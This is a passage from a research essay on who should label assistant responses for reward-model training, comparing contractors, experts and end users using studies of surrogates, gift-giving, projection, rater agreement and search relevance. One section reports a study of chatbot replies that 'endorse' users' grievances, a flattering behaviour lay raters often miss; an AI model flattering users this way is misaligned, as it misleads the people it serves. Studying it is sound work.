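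| Evidence about what would happen to her | People who know tenancy law, ideally with her lease in front of them | The other response would have left her better off | Somebody is mistaken, possibly the majority |
| Evidence about what tenants prefer | A representative sample of tenants, or people who know them well | Most tenants like her would prefer the other response | Tenants differ, and the proportions are worth keeping |
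| An exercise of authority | A representative group with a right to decide | No outside standard applies, within reason | Votes to count by a fair rule |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI screened labelers for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75 per cent. The annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* similarly had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80 per cent of 20 practice pairs before starting work.

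But OpenAI also asked its labelers to infer what the user wanted, so its own aim depended on what someone else wanted. Coyne allows for this, saying that designers who want to track an outside standard should choose raters who can track it rather than ones who resemble them. Agreement with OpenAI's researchers is therefore a good test only if the researchers are good judges of what helps customers.

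Coyne also criticizes the instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because labelers can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. The three questions create the same difficulty. Suppose half the raters answer the choice question and pick A, and the other half answer the benefit question and pick B. They could all be right, but a reward model trained on their labels would give A and B equal scores.

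If everyone answers the benefit question, adding raters can help. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority among 11 raters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and among 101 raters about 98 per cent. But suppose most people wrongly believe that leases normally have break clauses, so that each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time. The majority among 101 raters is then right about 2 per cent of the time, so the minority's answer is the better one to use.

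### Whether a lone contractor has any say

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator. If so, an annotator's label can be evidence of what is good for the tenant but cannot settle it.

A label is evidence about a question only if the rater would have been less likely to give it had the answer been different. Suppose a contractor compares two responses to a tenant and picks A because he likes finished drafts. He would have picked it whatever tenancy law required, so his label is evidence about his taste. Even a careful contractor can go only by what he knows about leases in general, so at best his label is evidence about tenants who might have typed the same words.

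The denial of authority is easier to defend. Coyne mentions consent, serving people's ends, and democratic representation among the ways of acquiring authority. OpenAI notified the customers whose requests it used that their data could go into training, but accepting that is not consenting to let a stranger decide what is good for you. A housing lawyer who had read the lease could serve the tenant's ends by telling her what to do. He would have standing because of his knowledge and because she asked him, but he would still have no special standing on whether leaving is worth four months' rent.

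Coyne thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could have authority if the designers accepted it. Such a group might reasonably set a rule for everyone, such as whether an assistant may draft a legal notice without seeing the contract. But the group would have no more right than the contractor to decide what the tenant should give up to leave.

Contractors do have power, however. Most of OpenAI's comparisons received only one judgment, so a contractor's choice usually went into training without a second opinion. On the extension model, the company remains fully responsible for the result. Coyne warns that a developer may appear to shift responsibility onto its raters by advertising them as independent while still controlling their judgments.

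The tenant does have authority over her own affairs, so her choice of A can settle which answer she gets, even if B would have been better for her. But once a developer trains on her choice, it also affects the answers other tenants get, and she has no more authority over their affairs than the contractor has over hers.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and rules. The paper's examples are style, political controversy, offensiveness and factual accuracy. They don't include what is good for a particular user. For the tenant's request, people who know tenancy law could judge whether an answer gets the law right, and the company could decide on the tone. The tenant would still decide whether leaving is worth the money, and raters could judge only how well each response helps her decide.

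## How accurately people judge what is good for someone else

A rater can understand a question about another person's good and still answer it badly. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have measured how well people judge on behalf of patients, spouses, friends and strangers. Most of these studies compare the judgment with what the other person says she wants or how she says she felt, so they are better evidence of how well people judge someone's choices and satisfaction than of how well they judge what benefits her.

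### Relatives who decide for patients

A patient's surrogate, who is either next of kin or someone the patient named in advance, is usually supposed to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) explains that researchers use hypothetical cases to test surrogates' accuracy because an unconscious patient can't say whether the surrogate was right. They might ask a patient to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. She says whether she would want treatment, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer.

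*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin.

That is better than chance, but chance is a low standard when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 pairs, gives enough detail to compare surrogates with someone who always guesses the most common choice. In its first scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted the choice correctly 96 per cent of the time, but 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always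 guessed the drug would have done slightly better. The same is true of the next two scenarios.

| Choice in the scenario | Surrogates who predicted correctly | Patients who gave the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% (the drug) |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% (the drug) |
| The drug or a place in a standard randomized trial | 74% | 78.5% (the drug) |

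Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the first scenario, 97.5 per cent of both patients and surrogates said yes to the drug. Randomly pairing surrogates with patients would still have produced matching answers 95.1 per cent of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was therefore only 0.18. In a fourth scenario, about joining a trial with a more flexible design, kappa was −0.02.

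The pooled figure of 68 per cent has the same weakness. It doesn't show how much surrogates knew about their own relatives unless we also know how many patients gave the most common answer in each scenario.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate when they had talked with the patient about treatment beforehand. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy, though families who discuss such things may differ in other ways too. The review also reports that surrogates in a 1997 experiment became more accurate after hearing the patient discuss her values, but accounts of that result conflict. More recent work is mostly discouraging. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, such conversations seem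 only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) said that earlier talks made them confident they were deciding rightly, but their confidence is not evidence of accuracy.

Meeker and Jezewski (2005) reviewed 51 studies of family decisions at the end of life and also found low to moderate accuracy. Accuracy was higher in more extreme scenarios, when surrogates had to commit to an answer, and when researchers explicitly told them to decide as the patient would. The effect of that instruction suggests that some surrogates had not been trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a survey in which 78 per cent of surrogates cared more about the patient's well-being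 than about the patient's preferences. A daughter who thinks this way may know that her father would refuse a ventilator and still agree to it because she wants to do him good. Researchers would count her answer as an error of prediction.

### Gifts and what recipients would pay for them

People who buy presents also choose for others, and economists can measure in dollars how well they do. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, starts from the argument that a recipient with $50 in cash who knows what is available buys whatever she likes best. A giver with the same $50 can improve on her choice only if he knows of something she would like and hasn't discovered. Otherwise he can at most match it, and any mismatch wastes part of the money.

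Waldfogel surveyed Yale undergraduates about their holiday presents. In January 1993, 86 students estimated that their gifts had cost the givers $438 on average and that, leaving sentiment aside, they would have paid $313 for the same things. The ratio of value to cost, averaged across students, was 66 per cent. In March, another 58 students reported how much cash they would find as good as each gift, and the average was 87 per cent of cost. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel expected the true figure to lie between the two.

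In the March survey, recipients valued presents from friends at 99 per cent of cost, from partners at 92, from parents and siblings at about 86, from aunts and uncles at 64, and from grandparents at 63. Waldfogel attributes the differences to how well givers know the recipient's preferences. The data only roughly fit this explanation, because siblings averaged 20 years old, about the same as the recipients, but their gifts were valued no more highly than parents' gifts. The figure for friends is also based on just 31 gifts, with a standard error of almost 15 points. Grandparents do seem to have been less sure what recipients wanted, since they gave cash or gift certificates 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for givers overall.

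Other economists got very different results, which Principe and Eisenhauer (2009) review in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*. Solnick and Hemenway surveyed students, staff and members of the public in 1996 and found that recipients valued gifts at 214 per cent of cost. Waldfogel replied that participants, who described only three gifts each, had probably picked the ones they prized most. Solnick and Hemenway also asked how much cash would make the recipient "equally happy", and Ruffle and Tykocinski later showed that this phrase produces higher values than Waldfogel's question about indifference. But wording does not explain all the positive results. List and Shogren used an auction, in which 36 students had an incentive to state their values honestly, and found that gifts were worth 121 to 135 per cent of cost.

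Earlier studies had relied on recipients to guess what their gifts cost, so Principe and Eisenhauer sent 105 students to find the actual prices. The guesses were very accurate on average ($228 against $225), and recipients valued the gifts at about 93 per cent of the market price. They valued gift cards at only 86 per cent. If bad guesses about taste explained the loss, gift cards should have done better, because the recipient chooses the item herself. The card does limit her to one shop, but some of the shortfall may come from asking people to price things they already own.

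It is better to compare gifts with what people buy for themselves than with the price paid, since shoppers often value a purchase at more than they paid. In 2005, Waldfogel estimated that recipients valued gifts 10 to 18 per cent less, per dollar spent, than their own purchases. That loss is modest, and it comes from givers who mostly knew the recipient well and could choose from everything in the shops.

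### When one's own taste is a good guide

A man who gives his sister the novel he has just enjoyed is projecting, which means using his own taste as a guide to hers. Psychologists have often treated projection as a bias. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House reported four studies in which people who gave a particular response thought it was more common than people who gave a different one did. In one sample described in an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the 30 per cent of students who believed that aliens with advanced technology exist estimated that about 60 per cent of their peers agreed. Neither teaching people about the effect nor paying them well for accuracy seems to remove it.

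Still, people who overestimate how many others share their views can predict others' attitudes better by relying on those views than by ignoring them. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. He calculated that 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. This varied greatly with whom they were predicting. Of those who predicted for consumers in general, 63 per cent gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16 per cent for fellow students and 24 per cent for spouses.

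Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are two options, a share $p$ of the people being judged prefer the first, and a share $q$ of the raters prefer it for themselves. If every rater answers for a randomly chosen person as he would for himself, the chance that he is right is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

When 90 per cent of raters and 90 per cent of the people they judge for prefer the first option, raters who project their own preferences onto others are right 82 per cent of the time. If only 30 per cent of raters prefer it and the other group is unchanged, projection is right 34 per cent of the time. Projection is more accurate than a coin toss when the two majorities prefer the same option and less accurate when they differ.

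A coin flip is again easy to beat. In the first case, a rater who always gave the majority view would be right 90 per cent of the time, even if his own taste was unusual. But he would need to know what most people want, and Hoch's participants had trouble picking out useful information about other people and applying it consistently. That is why many of them would have predicted better by relying on their own views.

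### Imagining the other person, and asking her

Putting yourself in the other person's shoes, the usual advice for avoiding projection, did not consistently improve accuracy in 25 experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018). Before running the experiments, the researchers described several accuracy tests to 336 people online, and 68 per cent expected the advice to improve the results.

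In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photographed face or telling real smiles from fake ones. Those told to imagine being the other person did slightly worse than those given no special instruction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine, participants mostly predicted what a partner or a stranger would like or believe. Imagining the other person's view made the average error a little larger and did not change the number of exactly correct answers. Participants who did so relied somewhat less on their own view, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

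The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about half or all of the statements. Their partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to guess the numerical ratings.

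| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.35 to 7.43 | 13.53 to 14.45 |
| Asked about all of them | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Blind guessing would get about three of the 20 exactly right, so people who had been together for ten years on average did surprisingly little better than chance when they relied on imagination. Predictors in every condition greatly overestimated their scores, and their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy.

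Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, so one answer gave little information about the others. This may also be why earlier conversations help surrogates so little. For example, a surrogate who has heard someone say they don't want to be a burden still can't be sure whether that person would accept a feeding tube for a month.

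Imagining a day at the office is arguably poor preparation for a question about Paris. Two earlier experiments with couples avoided this problem by telling predictors to imagine their partner's reaction to each statement. Doing so raised the number of exact answers from 4.89 to 6.00 out of 21 in one experiment, but lowered it from 4.64 to 4.03 in the other, so it may sometimes help, but not reliably.

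A more serious limit is that the experiment measured accuracy against what the partner said, so asking her was bound to do well. If she is wrong about how much she would enjoy a year in Paris, someone who asks her will adopt her mistake and be scored as accurate.

### People who have already been there

Other people can sometimes correct this kind of mistake. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested whether a stranger's report could predict someone's enjoyment better than her own forecast. In one experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and read his profile. Others learned only how much a woman they had never met had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment much more accurately.

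In the other experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. The feedback was negative, and some students read all of it before predicting, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009). Others knew only how a stranger had felt on receiving it, and their predictions were again more accurate.

Participants in both experiments nevertheless expected the direct information to be more useful, and after the dates the women still said they would strongly prefer a profile and photograph next time. *Pleasure by Proxy*, in Harvard Magazine, puts the improvement at 30 to 60 per cent, but the dating result comes from 25 women, too few to estimate its size with much confidence.

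These experiments might seem to show that strangers are good judges of what will please us. But the stranger made no forecast for anyone. She went on the date and reported how much she had enjoyed it, and the participant used that report to predict her own reaction. A stranger who had only read the man's profile would have been guessing from the same material as the participant, with less knowledge of the participant's taste. The advantage came from having had the experience. (The observers in the colonoscopy study, who also did well, had not had the procedure themselves but had watched the patient go through it.)

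The method also requires that people react alike. Gilbert thinks people exaggerate how different they are, and he may well be right about short dates and harsh evaluations. But the participants were all undergraduates, and people probably differ more about whether life on a ventilator is worth having than about whether they enjoy a five-minute date with the same man.

How well people can judge an outcome also depends on when they are asked. A woman who has been on a five-minute date can say how it went as soon as it ends. A tenant who moved out last week can describe the move, but she doesn't yet know whether her landlord will demand four more months' rent.

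### What to check in a group of raters

Researchers can measure how well a group of raters judges for others by comparing the raters' judgments with answers from a sample of the people they judged for. If the raters were predicting choices, researchers can compare each prediction with what the person chose, but if the raters were judging benefit, researchers have to wait and find out from each person how things went.

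- **The commonest answer.** Raters know something about individuals only if they are right more often than someone who always gives the commonest answer. A high percentage proves little without this comparison, as the surrogates who scored 96 per cent show.
- **Shared taste.** Have the raters answer the same questions for themselves. Where most of them want what most of the people they judge for want, their own taste will help them. Where the majorities differ it will mislead them, and more raters of the same kind will not help.
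- **Experience of the event.** Find out which raters have been through the thing in question, long enough ago to know how it ended, and score them separately. Someone who has merely read a description has no such advantage.
- **Information from the person.** Give some raters her own answer on the exact point at issue and see how much they improve. If they improve a lot, the others were missing something that they could have learned by asking. General background about her is a poor substitute, even for someone who has lived with her for ten years.
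- **The question they answered.** Raters who judge her good will look inaccurate if one scores them against her choices, and the reverse. Tell them which to judge, and ask afterwards which they did.

Raters' confidence is not worth recording as a test of their accuracy. Among the couples, the correlation between a predictor's confidence rating and the number of answers they got exactly right was 0.12.

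## Labels from hired contractors

Developers test the contractors they hire mostly by comparing their labels with those of the developers' own staff or of other contractors. The person who will use the response takes no part in either test.

### Selection and training

Candidates for InstructGPT's labelling team went through four tests. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI's researchers compared the flags with their own. They ranked responses to customers' requests, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own too. They wrote answers to a few sensitive requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues set soft cutoffs of 75 per cent for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, and they made the final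 choice subjectively.

OpenAI wanted people who would notice sensitive content and judge it as its researchers did, and these tests suit that purpose. They don't measure whether a candidate can tell what a stranger needs. A candidate who had spent ten years advising tenants might see that response A could cost the tenant asking for help several months' rent. If the researchers, who knew less about the subject, had ranked A first, she would have lost marks for ranking it lower.

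Training contractors can also change their labels in ways nobody intended. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors had come to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this from them. Favouring a hedged answer would help the tenant, because the answer to her question depends on something the assistant can't see. A contractor who applies the rule to every request will therefore make some labels better and others worse.

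### Missing context, missing expertise and little time

OpenAI told contractors to skip a request if the task was very unclear, and generally to skip an evaluation if they lacked the expertise for it. For simple requests in languages they didn't speak, some used a translation service instead. These rules are sensible, but they only work when the contractor notices that he is missing something. He would probably skip a question about an unfamiliar programming library but evaluate the tenant's question because it looks easy.

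Skipping also affects which requests get labels. If contractors pass over the hard legal and medical questions, the reward model has to score answers to them using what it learned from easier ones.

There is little published evidence on how time and pay affect comparison labels. Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a voluntary survey, and on the whole they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. Contractors who feel well treated may take more care, but the survey didn't measure accuracy. OpenAI kept the team small so its researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who did the task full-time. Full-time contractors get more practice than people who label for an hour, but they are also more exposed to the researchers' views.

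### What 73 per cent agreement can show

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Two people choosing between two responses by coin flip would agree half the time, so the contractors clearly had something in common, but they could have agreed and still been wrong about what was good for the customer.

Suppose that for every request one of the two responses is better for the person who asked. When two contractors disagree, exactly one of them has picked the better response. They disagree in 27.4 per cent of cases, which adds 13.7 points to their average accuracy. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the other 72.6 per cent of cases add between 0 and 72.6 points. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 14 to 86 per cent.

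One can narrow this by assuming that contractors are all equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

which has two solutions, 84 per cent and 16 per cent. For most requests 84 is surely the better guess, since people can usually tell a clear answer from a muddled one. But that guess comes from what we know about people, and the agreement rate fits both solutions equally well. Independence also fails when contractors share a mistaken assumption about leases, and then they can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

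OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These contractors agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, more than the screened group did, so a developer choosing between the two groups by agreement alone would have picked the unscreened one.

Comparing contractors' labels with researchers' labels measures conformity, and giving a contractor the same pair twice measures consistency. A contractor who always picks the longer response is consistent, and his labels may also match the researchers' if they like long responses. These checks are still worth running because a failure can reveal a problem. If contractors split evenly over a pair, either half of them are wrong, the request is ambiguous, or the instructions are unclear.

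OpenAI also tested whether its reward model had learned only the habits of particular people. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by contractors it had trained on and 69.6 per cent of choices by those it hadn't. The drop was small, so most of what the model learned from one group of contractors applied to another. But all five groups were contractors, and customers might have chosen differently.

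### Users and outsiders on the same conversation

To find out whether outsiders are right about a user, researchers have to ask the user as well. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compares users' ratings with outsiders' ratings for 96 conversations between people and a chatbot. In 50 of them, the person described an emotional experience and the chatbot tried to respond with empathy. In the other 46, the person explored a topic such as the piano. Each user rated their conversation from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they liked it. Three outsiders then read the conversation and answered the same questions "as if they were the users".

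The outsiders' average rating for liking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the user's in the emotional conversations, too weak to distinguish from chance. In the factual ones, the correlation was 0.35. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it 3.67. This user had rated the chatbot 5 for consistency and 4 for empathy, but 1 for how well its style matched their own, a mismatch that outsiders can easily miss.

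The outsiders also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was below 0.25 for every question, and this much disagreement would weaken any correlation with the user. Numaya and colleagues paid $5 for a session of ten conversations, each about 20 messages long, and planned about 20 minutes for it, which left only about two minutes to read each conversation and answer the questions. Nobody varied the time, so it is unclear how much better the outsiders would have done with more.

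In the factual conversations, the outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency correlated with the user's liking at 0.47, compared with 0.35 for their ratings of how much they would have liked the conversation as the user. Raters may be more useful when they report something they can see in the text than when they imagine being someone else. That fits the couples who did no better when they imagined their partner's day. But the result is from 46 conversations and did not appear in the emotional ones (0.17).

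A rating of a whole conversation is harder to match than a choice between two replies, so these correlations probably understate how well contractors do at comparisons. They also measure agreement with what users liked, which is closer to what satisfied them than to what benefited them. If a user disliked a conversation because the chatbot told them an unwelcome truth, an outsider who approved of it would be counted as mistaken.

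Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, found a similar gap with older models. When people used language models to summarize text, their judgments of the models' performance differed from those of outside annotators.

### Search engines and the people who wrote the query

Researchers evaluate search engines with test collections, sets of search topics and documents in which people have marked the relevant documents for each topic. They have long had to decide who should judge relevance. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three classes of judge. Gold judges had created the topic and were experts in the task behind it, silver judges were experts but hadn't created the topic, and bronze judges weren't experts and hadn't created the topic. A contractor labelling the tenant's request is usually a bronze judge,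 and a housing lawyer who had never met her would be a silver one.

The three groups agreed very little about which documents were relevant. But when the researchers scored search systems using each group's judgments, they found only small, consistent differences in the scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may be able to replace the others, with some caution, but that gold judges are preferable.

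Later papers report similar results. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) cites an earlier experiment by Voorhees in which changing the assessors left the ranking of systems largely intact. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes a more recent test in which two new annotators for each topic re-judged a widely used collection. The new annotators also often disagreed with the original judgments, but the ranking of systems stayed stable.

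Rankings can be stable even when individual judgments are unreliable, because a ranking averages over many topics. An assessor who is too strict about one document lowers the score of every system that returned it, and mistakes on different topics partly cancel. Similarly, contractors could reliably identify the better of two assistants over thousands of requests and still often be wrong about which response suits a particular tenant. Ouyang and colleagues found that the unscreened contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones.

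This is reassuring for a developer deciding which assistant to release, but less so for one training a reward model, which has to score each response to each request. Averaging helps the reward model learn that people like clear writing, but not that a particular tenant's lease has no break clause.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments* also treated the new annotators' judgments as if they were a search engine's results and scored them against the official ones. On a scale where a perfect ordering of the top ten results scores 1, it puts a reasonable upper bound at about 0.81, because relevance is ambiguous. The best systems could no longer be meaningfully told apart from human judges. A system that scores much higher may have learned the official assessors' particular tastes, which would be no use to anyone else who typed the query. (Even a gold judge may have invented the topic for the test,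 like the crowdworker who asks about a lease she doesn't have.)

### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Sometimes neither the user nor an untrained outsider notices what a response is doing. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. For 30 of the posts, 94 American adults with no clinical role in the study rated the replies, with about three people rating each one. Two annotators from a university's counseling program independently coded 60 of the same 90 replies.

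Everyone looked for nine behaviours, which fall into three groups. Soothing includes telling the person that their feelings are understandable. Reframing includes offering another way to see the situation. Endorsing means agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or with their moral judgment of the other people involved, or intensifying the emotion. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday out of spite, "that must have hurt" is soothing and "she clearly wanted to hurt you" is endorsing.

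Chi and colleagues used the trained annotators' labels as the reference wherever both annotators agreed that a behaviour was present or absent. Sensitivity is the share of behaviours the annotators marked present that a majority of lay raters also marked present. Specificity is the share of behaviours the annotators marked absent that the lay majority also marked absent.

| Behaviour | Lay sensitivity | Lay specificity | Agreement between the trained annotators (kappa) |
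|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Lay raters rarely saw endorsement where there was none, but they missed 12 of the 30 instances that both trained annotators had found, even though the questionnaire included direct questions about these behaviours. With only 30 instances, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 42 to 75 per cent.

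Asking lay raters about general helpfulness did not reveal the difference either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the plain version 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. Yet across the roughly 9,000 replies in the full study, the friend version endorsed more than the plain one and the therapist version endorsed less. A developer who collected only helpfulness scores from such raters would have had little reason to train the assistant toward either the friend or the therapist version.

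The reliability of the 60 per cent figure depends on the trained annotators' ratings used as the reference, and the two annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement. When Chi and colleagues compared the average lay rating with the average trained rating, agreement on endorsement was 0.41, about the same as between the two trained annotators. Averaging somewhat favours the lay raters in this comparison, but the result suggests that endorsement is hard for everyone to recognize.

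Endorsement isn't always a fault, either. If the sister really was spiteful, a friend who agrees is right. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether any reply left anyone better or worse off. The lay raters read replies to strangers' posts, so they weren't users, despite the paper's title. That makes them a fair model of untrained contractors, but the study doesn't show what the people who wrote the posts would have noticed.

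### When the rater has no settled preference

All these comparisons depend on the rater having a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't have one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

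Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing sets of ratings for scores that reflected no real preference and for preferences made up on the spot. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same request at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. Because they picked the cases for being inconsistent, these shares don't show how common either problem is.

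In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency tended to go with leniency and did not cancel out.

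This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, which could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent raters with a questionnaire about candidates' backgrounds.

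The 18.6 per cent is not an error rate for comparison labels, because a rater whose sense of the scale drifts may give a response 60 one day and 80 the next, yet still prefer it to the same alternative on both days. People are also most likely to lack a settled view on value-laden questions such as harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choices between clearly better and worse responses are probably stable.

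A harm rating also differs from a label made for someone else because the rater is supposed to report his own view. If that view is unstable, the thing being measured is defective. A contractor choosing for the tenant is supposed to report what is good for her. His label would be wrong about her even if his preference for finished drafts had been stable all his life.

The pressure to answer without any basis does carry over. A contractor who doesn't know whether the tenant's lease has a break clause still has to pick a response, and his choice looks the same in the data as one made by somebody who had read the lease. Repeating the question may not expose the guess, because he may make the same one each time. Consistency checks also miss differences in how contractors interpret the question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive,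 yet each can answer with perfect consistency.

### What contractors can do that users can't

One reason to use contractors is that users often misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. Lee and colleagues had 350 people work on crossword puzzles for half an hour, each with help from one of four language models. Across all five puzzles, users rated OpenAI's TextDavinci the most helpful. But it clearly raised the share of correct letters on only one puzzle, and on another, people who used it did worse. A smaller model, when asked who won the 2018 World Cup, answered the United States. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook confident, fluent errors for help.

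These models were from 2022, and the outside check was the puzzle's solution, which contractors don't usually have. But a contractor can check a response against another outside source if the developer pays for the time. He could look up the law on ending a lease and find that the notice in response A leaves out something it must contain. The tenant probably couldn't, since she asked the assistant because she didn't know the law. Developers can also hire people with relevant knowledge, as Chi and colleagues did when they recruited from a counseling program, but they still have to ask for checking and allow time for it.

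Contractors can also apply one standard to thousands of requests. If a company decides that an assistant must not draft a legal notice without mentioning the contract, contractors can enforce this for every tenant, including those who would rather have the notice. When contractors misunderstand the rule, somebody can correct them. Users don't share a common rule, and a company can't realistically train them to follow one. But contractors will apply a bad rule just as consistently, as the answer about the pumpkin shows.

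Finally, a contractor has no stake in being flattered, which removes one motive for preferring the agreeable answer but doesn't help him spot it. Chi and colleagues' lay raters had no personal interest in the posters' quarrels and still missed two-fifths of the endorsements.

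## Labels from end users

A tenant who labels the answers to her own question knows why she wants to leave and how much rent she could afford to owe, which a contractor can't learn from the text. She can also check her lease, and if it has no break clause, she can see that response A is wrong for her.

An end user's label is closer to decision utility than a contractor's, but she usually gives it before acting on either answer, so it is still a prediction, in her case about her own later good. People can make such predictions badly, as the women in the speed-dating experiment did when they relied on the man's photograph and profile.

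### Real needs and test requests

These advantages depend on the rater having a real need. A Chatbot Arena visitor might type the tenant's question only to test the models. He has no lease to check, but his vote looks the same in the data as the tenant's.

One way around this is to use questions people have already asked for their own reasons. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants each collected about 100 recent questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The researchers generated two new answers to each question, one with access to personal facts about the participant and one without, and picked 15 pairs per person in which those facts made a substantial difference. The participants had really needed answers when they first asked, though by then many had presumably found them elsewhere.

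Participants preferred the answer without personal facts more often than the one with them, though an outsider might assume that the more personal answer would suit them better. When the researchers told the model to use personal facts where appropriate, participants preferred the answer that used them in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9 per cent. When the researchers told it to use such facts whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent.

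Ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few to say much about users in general, but these results show that first-party labels can be noisy for reasons other than the rater not knowing the user.

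### Telling attentive users from careless ones

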